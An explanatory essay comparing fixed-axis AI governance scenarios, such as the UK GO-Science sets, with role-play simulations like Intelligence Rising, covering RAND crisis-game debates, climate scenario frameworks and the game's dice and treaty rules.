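# Role-play simulations of AI governance as an alternative to fixed scenario axes

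## What is a governance axis, and what does a strategic simulation do instead?

Role-play simulations of AI governance are exercises in which people play governments and AI companies and act out, usually over a few hours, how those actors might handle increasingly powerful AI. "Governance" here covers the laws states impose on AI developers, the agreements states make with one another, and the limits companies accept voluntarily. Officials and researchers who want to think ahead about these things often use written scenarios instead. Both methods produce a narrative about the 2030s, but in many written scenarios the author makes a decision about governance before the story starts, while in a role-play the governance comes from what the participants do during the exercise.

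### How planners build scenarios from axes

A scenario here is a story about a possible future, not a forecast. Planners write several and ask how a policy would fare in each. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has done this twice for AI, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the procedure.

GO-Science began in 2023 by picking five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict with much confidence. These were capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It then turned each into an axis running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations, far too many to write up. So the team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, a method planners call morphological analysis, which left 13.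 Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the full narratives were drafted after that.

The 2026 edition has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, and again five scenarios, four of which have a predecessor in the earlier set. On the "Global cooperation" axis, a 1 means that rivalry over powerful and militarised AI brings fragmentation and conflict, and supply chains break down. A 5 means that states still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared governance standards and supply chains are fairly stable. A governance axis like this one is a dimension of a scenario set, such as strength of regulation or degree of cooperation, whose value the author assigns before writing the scenario. "Take-Off", for instance, has a 1 for cooperation, and its narrative describes an arms race as tense as the Cold War.

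### Eight combinations on one line

Three yes-or-no questions illustrate what can go missing: whether the leading states bind their own AI developers by law, whether there is an international agreement on AI that its signatories keep, and whether companies hold back more than they are forced to. The answers can combine in eight ways.

| Binding domestic control | Agreement that states keep | Restraint by companies | What such a world might look like |
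|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything holds: "strong governance" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Companies do the legal minimum and fight the rest |
| Yes | No | Yes | Orderly national industries, in countries that race each other |
| Yes | No | No | Each state forces reluctant companies into line, and no treaty holds |
| No | Yes | Yes | A treaty survives because companies go along with it, with no statute behind it |
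| No | Yes | No | Governments honour limits on their own military systems while private labs do as they please |
| No | No | Yes | Companies hold back though no state requires it |
| No | No | No | Nothing holds: "weak governance" |

An author who replaces the three questions with a single axis, from weak to strong governance, keeps the top and bottom rows and loses the six in between. A finer scale doesn't recover them. If the author grades governance from 0 to 3 by counting the yeses, a grade of 2 covers three quite different worlds, and so does a grade of 1. A government deciding whether to rely on a treaty would want to know which of the three it was in.

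**Bundling** means putting several separate governance variables on one axis in this way, so that they can only move together. This implies an empirical claim that domestic law, treaties and company restraint rise and fall together. The claim may be roughly true, but the author of the axis never has to argue for it.

Published scenario sets do combine separate factors into one. GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the 2023 paper behind the first UK scenarios, discusses American companies' voluntary safety commitments, the European Union's proposed AI rules and the standards of international bodies such as UNESCO under one uncertainty, "Geopolitical context". These roughly match the three columns of the table. In the 2026 edition, the cooperation axis still has three components: international cooperation, global conflict and supply chains. This makes it hard to score a world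 in which governments agreed on standards while a war elsewhere cut off the supply of chips.

The top score has a similar problem. GO-Science gave the scenario "Augmented Growth" a 5 for cooperation, although the chart beside the score shows something nearer 4. In the narrative, allies have set shared safety standards, but compliance with wider international baselines is only partial, and suspicion is growing that some nations are subverting them. The score reflects the existence of standards, but only the narrative covers whether everyone keeps them, which is the question in the table's second column.

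GO-Science has undone some of the bundling in its axes. Between the two editions, it separated labour displacement from adoption, so as not to conflate how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. It did not split governance in the same way. A state's control over its own AI companies falls under a different axis, "Distribution and model access", where the narratives are more nuanced than the scores. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" describe the US government's hold over its leading companies in almost the same words: a range of policy levers, short of full ownership. Yet one scenario has the highest score for global cooperation and the other has the lowest. The narratives therefore combine similar domestic control with opposite international conditions, which the cooperation scores alone don't show.

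### Combinations that drop out

**Exclusion** means leaving a combination of values out of a scenario set because the scenario writers judged it implausible or never considered it. Reducing 32 combinations to five stories makes some exclusion unavoidable, so the important choice is which combinations to leave out.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the published version of the first set, scores its five scenarios 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation, so none of them shows a world of high cooperation. This was partly deliberate. The report leaves out largely benign futures because most of the experts consulted thought that such futures would not come about without policy intervention. Yet it also lists stronger international collaboration among its "low regret" actions for policymakers, and it gives them no scenario that shows what such cooperation would be like or how it might go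 wrong.

"Augmented Growth", new in 2026, partly fills the gap, but it pairs high cooperation with a middling 3 for capability. The one scenario with capability at 5 has cooperation at 1. GO-Science writes that very capable AI could drive an arms race or mobilise cooperation, so it accepts that high capability and high cooperation could occur together. A version of the idea does appear in the universal adoption of industry safety standards, one of GO-Science's example shocks, which are surprises that users can try out against the scenarios.

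The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defined nine yes-or-no parameters, which make 512 possible combinations, and discarded those it found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant". Two of the nine concern relations between states. One is an escalating US–China rivalry, with both governments backing very large projects to outpace the other. The other is a binding multilateral agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, that restricts the most advanced models. None of the nine is about domestic regulation as such. The agreement counts as a "yes" once the parties have established it, so the definition doesn't distinguish a treaty that everyone honours from one that suffers **defection**, meaning that a party breaks it, openly or in secret, after signing.

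One of the discarded pairs is an arms race in a world where AI cannot yet speed up AI research and development at least threefold. The think tank thought this unrealistic because states would be unlikely to make AI a top security priority without that acceleration. Discarding this pair removes 128 of the 512 possible combinations of the nine parameters. About a year later, a GO-Science report described arms-race dynamics "as we see today". The think tank's definition of a race sets a much higher bar, so the report doesn't refute its judgement, but it does suggest that a plausibility filter can become outdated quickly. The think tank also dropped the case of powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

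Neither organisation attaches probabilities to its scenarios, so readers of the finished stories can't tell whether the authors judged a missing combination unlikely or never considered it.

### Values that stay put

**Freezing** means holding a governance value constant through a scenario, so that nothing anyone does can change it. Each of the eight rows above is frozen in this way. If the answers could change every two years over a decade, there would be five periods with eight possibilities in each, or 8⁵ = 32,768 different histories. Freezing keeps only the eight in which nothing changes. Most of the others are uninteresting, but some matter a lot, such as one where states sign a treaty in the second year, one of them cheats in the fourth, and a scandal leads to a tougher treaty in the eighth.

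GO-Science deliberately wrote its first set of UK scenarios "policy off", with no new UK government measures, while admitting it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The 2026 edition does the same. It also lists, among the conditions behind its high-adoption scenarios, that neither regulation nor a public backlash has prevented the events they describe, and states that this condition holds in every scenario in the set.

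An official who wants to know whether a plan would survive in a hostile world needs that world to stay hostile while she tests the plan, much as an engineer needs a steady wind in a wind tunnel. GO-Science's glossary gives "wind-tunnelling" as another name for this kind of test. Keeping conditions fixed becomes a problem when someone wants to study how governance itself might arise or collapse.

Governance can also change within written scenarios, and it does so considerably in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, a wave of automated hacking leads the US, the EU and China to rush through harmonised laws against the open publication of large models. The authors decided that China would pass the law. They had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but they wrote a second ending after outside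 experts suggested that a long, polarised stand-off was also possible. But nobody had to speak for the Chinese government and accept or reject the deal.

### What a simulation does

A **strategic simulation** is an exercise in which people play states, companies or other actors, and their interacting decisions determine what happens. "Game" is a common synonym. The form developed from military war games, by way of the "serious games" that policymakers and organisations use for planning. A **tabletop exercise** is a simulation that participants play by discussion over a few hours. It usually has one **facilitator**, who runs the game, rules on the moves and narrates the state of the world. **Adjudication** means deciding what follows from the players' moves, by rule, by dice or by the facilitator's judgement.

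*Intelligence Rising*, which began at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, is a game of this type about the future of AI. Four to twelve people play elected officials and their AI advisers, or the heads of technology companies and their executives. A session takes about four hours, and each round represents two years.

In the first round of a hypothetical session, the team playing the United States puts its AI companies under a licensing law. In the second, it signs a treaty with the team playing China that limits the training of the largest models. In the third, the China team secretly continues training, and a company team, afraid of losing its lead, does the least that its licence allows. This puts the game in the fourth row of the table, with binding domestic control, no agreement that states keep, and no restraint by companies. Nobody picked that row, and the game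 may not stay there. If the US team discovers the secret training, it could withdraw from the treaty, or demand inspections and get them.

On an axis, then, governance is an input. In a simulation it is an output, something to read off at the end from what people did. (Whether people in a room are a good source for it is a separate matter.)

Every simulation also has inputs. In the earliest version of Intelligence Rising, players could choose any action, and an expert facilitator told them the results. The designers later fixed much more in advance: which actors exist, what powers and resources they have, which lines of research are open to them, how actions resolve and how random events occur. According to CSER, these changes made sessions more consistent and let people with less expertise run them. The changes also limit the kinds of governance that can emerge. If nobody plays a court,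 a parliament or a small country, only the facilitator can introduce what it might have done.

Some inputs make particular outcomes more likely. CSER describes interactions between teams as "adversarial", with conflicting objectives, in a highly competitive environment. When such a game produces a race between companies or states, the race comes partly from the game's design. The early sessions also typically ran until the arrival of **radically transformative AI** (RTAI), the most advanced level of AI in the game, with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. That endpoint makes it awkward to play out a future in which governments agree never to build RTAI.

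In one respect, the inputs of a simulation are harder to check than those of an axis. Anyone can look up the 5 that GO-Science gave "Augmented Growth" and object to it. In the imagined session, the treaty's survival depended on whether the secret training was discovered, and if no rule covers that, the facilitator has to decide. The facilitator's belief about how easily spies detect secret training appears only in that ruling, so someone who later reads that the treaty collapsed may attribute the collapse to the players.

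## Why let players produce governance instead of assigning it a value?

If a facilitator's unstated beliefs can decide whether a treaty survives, a game needs some advantage over a written scenario to be worth running. The argument that it has one rests on three premises:

1. The state of governance results from decisions that several actors make in response to one another.
2. One analyst, however good, can't list every move that several opposed actors might make.
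3. People who take on the roles and respond to one another will make some of the moves that the analyst missed.

If all three are true, a game will sometimes reach a state of governance that no scenario writer would have thought of. We can't infer from this how likely that state is.

The premise about interaction fits some parts of governance better than others. A treaty needs at least two parties, and each is more likely to keep it if it believes the others are doing so. A company's restraint depends on its rivals in much the same way. Domestic law fits less well because a parliament can pass a statute without any foreign government's consent, though the state may enforce it more or less strictly once another country starts to catch up. Governance also depends on things nobody decides, such as how hard it is to detect a secret training run.

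### Schelling on what one analyst can't do

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2005 and worked for many years on nuclear strategy, gave the best-known statement of the premise about lists. *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987), his chapter in the book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, begins with the more ordinary attractions of games. They hold people's attention, let players try policies they would hesitate to propose in earnest, and let someone cast as a foreign leader mock his own government with little risk. Schelling valued these benefits, but he thought ordinary analysis could in principle reach anything games could, with one exception. His "impossibility theorem" holds that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

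The theorem is close to a tautology, since anything a person puts on the list has already occurred to them. It applies to committees as well as individuals, and to the players in a game.

It also weakens the axis method less than it may seem to. The table in the previous section lists all eight combinations of answers to its three yes-or-no questions, but it may be missing a fourth question. If a company moves its data centres to a country that has signed nothing and regulates nothing, none of the three columns records the move, and the author will add one that does only if the possibility occurs to her. The table also leaves out the routes from one row to another, including some that nobody has imagined.

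Schelling made an older argument that holds even if nobody overlooks anything. In a passage of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that Zeckhauser (1989) quotes in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, he argued that when decision-makers share some interests and clash over others, we need some observation to know how they will behave towards each other and what they will expect of each other. He compared using deduction alone to proving by logic that a joke is funny. In his most famous example, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. An analyst could list every street corner and still not know which one they would choose. Two governments bargaining over a cap on AI training would be in a similar position, because they could settle on many different numbers and each has to guess which one the other will see as a natural place to stop.

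### Will players do any better?

One reason to expect players to find things that analysts miss is that a role changes what a person notices. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), which describes early versions of Intelligence Rising, cites an experiment in which people with identical data made different forecasts depending on the role they had been told to play. In another, role-players interpreted the same briefing material differently. Psychologists would call this bias, but it is useful in a game because someone whose job is to protect a company's lead will probably read a draft treaty looking for a way around it.

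In the unstructured sessions of Intelligence Rising, the designers also told players to be realistic without being too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. Players broke up technology companies, lured researchers across borders and interfered with public debate. When a later version introduced fixed rules for research, some players worked around them by inventing products or founding new organisations.

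A Cold War game gives a clearer example of what play can add to a plan. A participant in crisis games of the early 1960s described it to WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston. Several NATO governments had agreed that a crisis would go through stages, and had decided in advance what to do in each. French, British, German and American players tested the procedure for about two and a half days. At the end, everyone agreed that the procedure had mainly changed the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. The players still made the same points as before. An author scoring this alliance on an axis for cooperation might well have given it the highest score for having agreed rules. An AI treaty whose restrictions begin once a model becomes "dangerous" could have the same problem.

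However, players can only make moves that the game allows. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared the results of earlier military planning games with what later happened, and found that "too limited a menu of choices" was one of the main reasons for the differences. But Avin and colleagues found that the number of research options could overwhelm players, who then chose at random or took the first acceptable one. Many players also had little idea what the head of an AI lab cares about or can do. So the premise that players will make some of the missing moves seems right, but how many depends on who is playing and what the rules allow.

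### When does a problem suit role-play?

Avin and colleagues take three conditions for using role-play from a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson, and two more from a 2001 chapter by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. Parson had in mind problems whose stakes justify a large investment in understanding decisions, but that are too complex for standard decision-making procedures.

| Condition | From | Does AI governance meet it? |
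|---|---|---|
| Key outcomes depend on how several agents' decisions interact | Parson | Yes for treaties and company restraint, less clearly for domestic law |
| Nobody knows the full range of options well | Parson | Yes; even which organisations will matter is an open question |
| Many complex organisations may have to work together | Parson | Yes, but a small game can hardly represent them |
| Large changes are likely | Armstrong | Yes if AI advances quickly, less so for routine regulation |
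| The decision-makers are in conflict | Armstrong | Yes, though they also share some interests |

The condition about complex organisations is awkward for a tabletop exercise. An early structured version of Intelligence Rising had eight roles: a president and a defence chief each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Alphabet and Tencent. Each government was therefore two people who could settle a policy by talking to each other. In reality, a legislature has to pass a licensing law, agencies have to enforce it, and courts may strike down parts of it. A game of this size can show what a president might want from a company, but it is a poor test of whether the president's government could deliver its side of a bargain.

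Armstrong included the condition about large changes because forecasters can extrapolate from past cases when little is changing. Extrapolation may be enough for a minor amendment to an existing regulation, for example. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes fairly rapid technical progress, which experts disagree about. They chose this assumption partly because role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and partly for drama, and they mention the bias in every debrief.

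On their account, conflict matters because it brings out the surprising cases that a role-play is supposed to find. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes companies and nations that have strong incentives to compete by default, but concludes that good outcomes almost always require coordination. Schelling thought nobody could resolve this mixture of common and opposed interests by deduction. Some of the conflict in Intelligence Rising comes from its rules, but the surprising moves that follow may still be worth knowing about.

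### The argument at RAND

In 1964, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones were already arguing about how much a game can prove. They circulated their drafts through the internal mail at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he felt the issues were still relevant.

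Their subject was the crisis game, in which teams act out an international confrontation. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, attributed the name to the intensity and urgency of the typical problem. A RAND memorandum on its series of crisis games lists Levine among the participants and Jones among those who were principals throughout.

Levine worried most that players come to treat a game's story as evidence, when it is only one invented path. After living through one plausible sequence of events, they find it more real than the sequences they didn't play and begin to think it probable. He called the story "ersatz history" and the players "ersatz people", since they don't share the characteristics of the leaders they stand in for. He thought both problems made games a poor source even of hypotheses. He also predicted that if a game's written results could be read as a confirmed conclusion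 about policy, somebody would probably read them that way.

Schelling replied with a narrower definition of a game, which requires at least two separate centres of decision. Neither can see the other's plans or knows everything the other has decided, so people really misread each other, issue dares, bargain and try to convey intentions. One person can't produce that alone, and neither can a team that works together, because its members know what they meant. He added that a game can test how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a picture has to show it to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find, because she can't stop seeing it herself.

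Jones addressed the criticism that such games are ersatz history. He wrote that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still exist in a few years. He didn't claim that the games were a perfect guide to military planning, but he thought they were better than some alternatives, such as planning to fight the last war again.

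Schelling's reply successfully defends games as a source of ideas. If a player finds a loophole in a treaty, it doesn't matter that the session was invented, because a lawyer can check the loophole against the text afterwards. But the reply doesn't answer Levine's point about evidence, because a session still plays out only one of thousands of possible histories. Better storytelling can't solve this problem. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, whose work World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* summarises, attribute the power of war games to narrative, which gives players a stake in the outcome and makes their decisions more realistic. That involvement is also likely to make the path they took feel more probable than it was.

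The objection about ersatz people also holds, and RAND's history supports it. In the early 1950s, its mathematicians and social scientists both used political-military games to study nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons in their games, while the social scientists held back. Whether the players or the game designs explain the difference, someone who had seen only one group's games would have misjudged how settled the question of nuclear use was. Schelling's hidden-face test is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a signal that is obvious to a room of AI researchers may be lost on a head of state.

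Jones's defence is weaker for AI than it was for Cyprus. He was thinking of games set three or four years ahead, about disputes that were likely to last. Intelligence Rising covers a decade or so leading up to a technology that nobody has built. Armstrong recommends role-play where large changes are likely, but today's newspapers help least in those cases.

Later researchers found partial remedies. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a RAND game that they could record and rerun with a key variable changed. With enough reruns, a designer could learn whether a treaty collapsed because one side discovered secret training or would have collapsed anyway. Returning players remember the last run and new players bring different habits, so this isn't a clean experiment. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank that is assembling an archive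 of wargames, likewise recommends looking for patterns across many games. *Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic war games, accepts something close to Levine's description and treats games as "synthetic history", to be interpreted much as historians interpret real history, which seems a reasonable way to read a single session.

### How climate researchers handled policy

Climate researchers faced a similar choice when they wrote emissions scenarios. Future warming depends on emissions, which depend partly on climate policy, so the researchers had to decide whether to treat policy as an input or an outcome.

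In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Its 40 scenarios fell into four families, which differed in how far the world was globalising and whether economic growth or the environment took priority. None included new climate policies, such as meeting the Kyoto Protocol's targets, so they could serve as baselines, like GO-Science's "policy off" scenarios for AI. But governments in some scenarios adopted other policies, such as air pollution controls, that also affected greenhouse gas emissions, so the baselines did not fully exclude the effects of policy on emissions.

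In the 2010s, researchers replaced SRES with a framework with separate layers. One layer, the shared socioeconomic pathways, describes how population, economies and international relations might develop without new climate policy. Another, the shared climate policy assumptions, specifies the goals of climate policy, the measures governments use and the obstacles to carrying them out. A modeller can apply weak and strict climate policy to the same society and compare the costs.

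Climate researchers dealt with bundling by making policy a separate input rather than an outcome of play. This suited their purposes, since estimating what a policy would cost means holding it fixed. The framework is less useful for working out whether a world of hostile regional blocs would ever agree to strict limits, because the modeller has to assume an answer. The precedent therefore supports assigning AI governance a value when testing its effects, but the case for letting players produce it is stronger when the question is how governance would come about.

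### What an axis does better

An axis forces its author to consider combinations that no player would choose. The participant who spoke to WGBH recalled that his first crisis game was meant to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The organisers expected the war to turn nuclear so quickly that the important decisions would be made there. Over many games, little happened there because the players' wars rarely came close to using nuclear weapons. The control team, which ran the games, fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. He thought that senior American officials couldn't bring themselves to be reckless even in a game, and expected similar caution from the Soviets.

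This may have reflected well on the officials, but it didn't help anyone who needed to know how the headquarters would cope with a nuclear war. To find that out, someone has to write the war into the scenario.

AI games have the opposite blind spot, because players may rarely produce a world in which every company stops. In almost all the early structured sessions that Avin and colleagues describe, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. A grid includes a row in which companies hold back even though no state requires it, so a planner can study that world without waiting for players to choose it.

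People's choices and sense of what is believable are a poor guide to what deserves study. Avin and colleagues cite work by H. A. DeWeerd, also a principal in RAND's crisis games, on how readers respond to predictions. Readers tended to reject predictions that didn't match their own, but readily accepted the same events once they had happened. Scenario writers are presumably no different, so a grid loses the advantage of including hard-to-believe futures once they start removing combinations that look implausible, as both GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations did before writing their narratives.

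## How does Intelligence Rising turn players' moves into governance outcomes?

Players in Intelligence Rising can propose almost anything, because the game doesn't screen out implausible futures before a session starts. The facilitator considers plausibility only after a player proposes a move, when deciding how likely it is to work. Since 2017, the designers have added rules that settle some of those questions in advance.

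### From a free-form exercise to a game with rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the game to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of CSER. The exercise had three participants and, according to CSER, "did not end well". Avin's review of ways to study the future of AI, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), identifies high-quality role-plays as an important method and describes the game as a direct result of that conclusion.

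In the free-form games of the first two years, players chose their own roles, which over some 30 games included generals, health officials, weapons makers, campaign groups and the United Nations. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator to help decide results. Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of one such game, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment was 17.1%, a basic income kept most people content, and someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) that observers gave between a 25% and a 75% chance of being safe. China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. The only model behind these results, including the precise unemployment figure, was the facilitator's idea of how the world works. In the debrief, the designers asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator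 had resolved their actions.

The first version with a fixed structure came out of a five-day workshop at FHI in September 2019. It had four teams, each with at most two policy actions per turn and numerical scores for its budget and three kinds of power. It also laid out AI research as a "technology tree", in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. When the pandemic came, the designers moved the game to Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and began testing it in April 2020. They also simplified the technology tree, defined winning and losing, and added "concerns", predefined harms that follow from particular uses of AI unless the players address them. Face-to-face sessions resumed in 2022 with the same digital materials.

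In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain its rules. Going by the name, it presumably gives players a structured set of policies, as the technology tree does for research. That would help a team that can't think of a regulation, but it could also steer every team towards regulations the designers had already thought of.

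Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, from March 2025, describes the game in roughly its present form. People sit around a table with cards and dice, usually in four teams. The companies are now firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the organisers can add Google or another company if there are more players. An abbreviated version takes about three hours. CSER still lists two free-form formats, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

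### A turn from start to finish

All 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed used the online version without the policy tree. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces the game to new players, describes a game as four to six turns of about half an hour each.

The teams in the slides are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though some sessions had Microsoft or Baidu. Most teams have two or three members. Each turn, teams withdraw to a "headquarters" to plan, then negotiate with each other. A government might offer a company lighter regulation in return for military research, or two governments might sketch a treaty.

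Each team then commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public. The actions are open-ended, and teams describe them in their own words. The limit of two is meant to restrict how much a team can attend to. If the US team uses one action on chip factories and the other on calming unrest, it passes no AI law for two years, even if its players strongly support one.

At the same time, each team allocates its AI researchers, called "talent" in the game, which also represent data and computing power. They can do basic research or turn earlier research into products and capabilities. On the sample cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a general language model earns its developer one unit of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product that adds to the budget and an automated propaganda tool that adds to soft power. The online tree has two lanes, one for language and models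 of the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Each lane has four levels. At the last level, research leads to one of two forms of RTAI: AGI, which in the game means a system that pursues goals as an agent, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a broad collection of narrower systems.

The slides instruct teams to assign all their talent every turn, so a company can't show restraint by leaving its researchers idle. Players can still stop work on dangerous research, and in some games they did, but they have to move the researchers to something else, such as a product or one of the safety technologies on the tree.

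Teams can keep a policy action or a research allocation secret. No team knows what the others have chosen until all of them have committed. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Results of secret moves go privately to the team concerned, and everyone else gets a public update on the state of the world.

Because moves are resolved simultaneously, a government can't wait to see whether a company honours a promise before deciding how to regulate it that turn. It has to act on what the company's players told it during the negotiation, and if they lied, it can only respond two game years later.

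### Powers and dice

A policy action draws on one of the team's resources. Teams use hard power for military action and cyber power to hack other teams or defend against them. Soft power is the most versatile, since players can use it to shape public opinion, attract talent, influence world events and develop legislation. A team can also use its budget to hire researchers or strengthen its other powers.

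In the game, passing legislation is a use of soft power. Companies have soft power too, so the same kind of score measures a government's ability to pass a law and a company's ability to resist one. As a company grows more popular and influential, it becomes harder to control, even if the government's formal authority hasn't changed.

According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. The slides don't specify how many dice an action gets or how many successes it needs. Avin and colleagues give a clearer rule for research in the 2019 version, where a project gets one die for each unit of talent.

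The missing numbers greatly affect an action's chance of success. Each die fails with probability 2/3. If one success is enough, an action with n dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, because it fails only when every die does. If the facilitator asks for two successes, the chance is much lower.

| Dice | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
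| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

A team with three dice under a lenient facilitator would need seven to do as well under a strict one. The dice determine the final result, but the facilitator still chooses the odds, and a ruling that a law is "difficult" can matter more than several turns of accumulating power.

### Elections, takeovers and treaties

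Some rules apply to governance directly, such as the one that holds a US election every two turns. The facilitator rolls dice for the result but takes into account the economy, unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and other circumstances. If the presidency changes hands, the same players play the new administration. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who is in power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. That may well be true of the real world too, but the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report include no comparable event for China. If China looks steadier over a decade, part of the difference is therefore built into the rules.

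The US government also has to pass extra checks, compared with China's, when it tries to nationalise a company. The facilitator might test internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress, or have the government and the company roll against each other using soft power, to represent a legal challenge. In an example with invented numbers and an invented method of counting, the government has four dice, the company has three, and the government needs more successes than the company. The government's chance of succeeding falls from 80% without opposition to 44% with it. A Chinese team making the same move with four dice, and no challenge in court, would still have an 80% chance.

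The asymmetry clearly reflects the two political systems, and a game that ignored it would be less realistic. But it also fixes in advance which kinds of state control are easy to achieve. A **public-private partnership**, in which a state and a company develop AI jointly without full state ownership, may be easier for a US team to get because the company can agree to it. The facilitator represents the partnership by merging teams or creating a new organisation that nobody plays.

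After players sign a treaty, an optional rule lets the facilitator ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. The more effort went into verification, the harder it is to defect, so the rule rewards players who spend time on inspections during the negotiation.

The facilitator's check may also encourage defection a little, because it tells players who have just signed a treaty, and have no plans to break it, that breaking it is an option. Without the check, a treaty fails only if someone thinks of breaking it and uses an action or some researchers to do so. Real governments don't need reminding that they could cheat, so including the check may be more realistic than omitting it. But sessions with and without the check test different things, so a list of treaties that held or collapsed should record whether the facilitator used it.

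The game also keeps a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. If it reaches 0, everyone loses. Hostile acts between the United States and China lower the score, as do unaddressed concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. So when governments in the game spend their time reacting to harms that companies have already caused, this is some evidence about how players use their attention, but weaker evidence about whether real governments are bound to fall behind.

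### An invented turn

The following turn is a hypothetical example. We assume that a team rolls one die for each point of power or unit of talent it commits, and that one success is enough.

It is the third turn, and global stability stands at 6. During the negotiation the US and China teams agree to stop work on the next level of the technology tree. Both companies endorse the treaty. Each government uses one public action to sign it, and the players, who are short of time, write almost nothing about inspections. They then make these moves:

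| Team | Move | Open or secret | Dice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Passes a licensing law for the largest models | Open | 3 | 70% |
| China | Hacks Alphabet to copy its research | Secret | 4 | 80% |
| Alphabet | Puts two researchers on the forbidden next level | Secret | 2 | 56% |
| Tencent | Puts three researchers on a safety technology | Open | 3 | 70% |

The facilitator checks whether any players will defect from the treaty. The US and Tencent players say they will comply, while Alphabet's players admit in private that they won't. China's players say they are complying because the treaty forbids doing research, and they are only stealing it. The treaty doesn't cover theft, so the facilitator has to decide whether this is a breach, and allows it.

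The teams then roll their dice. The United States rolls 2, 4 and 6, so the licensing law passes. China rolls 1, 3, 3 and 5, and gets into Alphabet's systems. Alphabet rolls 3 and 4, and its secret project finds nothing. Tencent rolls 1, 2 and 4, so its safety research fails as well.

Alphabet has already broken its word, but in the public update the United States has a binding law, the two governments have a treaty, and both companies support it. The update therefore matches the top row of the table of eight combinations, where everything holds. China's players know about the breach because the facilitator has privately told them what their hackers found, but they can't expose Alphabet without admitting to the hack. Whether the treaty is still one "that states keep" depends on whether the US government is responsible for what Alphabet does, and the facilitator may have to rule on that next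 turn.

The players chose the treaty, the theft and the cheating, while dice rolls determined that the law passed and the research failed. The facilitator set the odds. If she had required two successes for the licensing law because Congress was divided, it would have failed on the same roll of 2, 4 and 6.

The chance that the law would pass and both secret projects would fail was about 6% (0.70 × 0.20 × 0.44). Each result is unremarkable on its own, but governance works as announced only if all three happen in the same turn. Adding more secret projects makes this less likely, unless the teams also invest in stopping them.

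### Winning, losing and the last roll

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* describes two ways to win. A team can raise one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest and keep it there for a full turn, or it can safely develop AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability collapses or if anyone develops either technology with insufficient safety measures.

Under the written conditions, a team can win only by getting well ahead of its rivals or by building RTAI. Keeping a treaty, or reaching the last turn in peace without RTAI, does not count as a victory. Players can still decide that they care about such outcomes, and they are asked in the slides to act as their characters might.

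Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly, though not explicitly, zero-sum. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is always another's loss, but in this game everyone can lose together. More than one team can develop RTAI by the end, and each then rolls separately for safety. If any of the systems is unsafe, the story ends badly.

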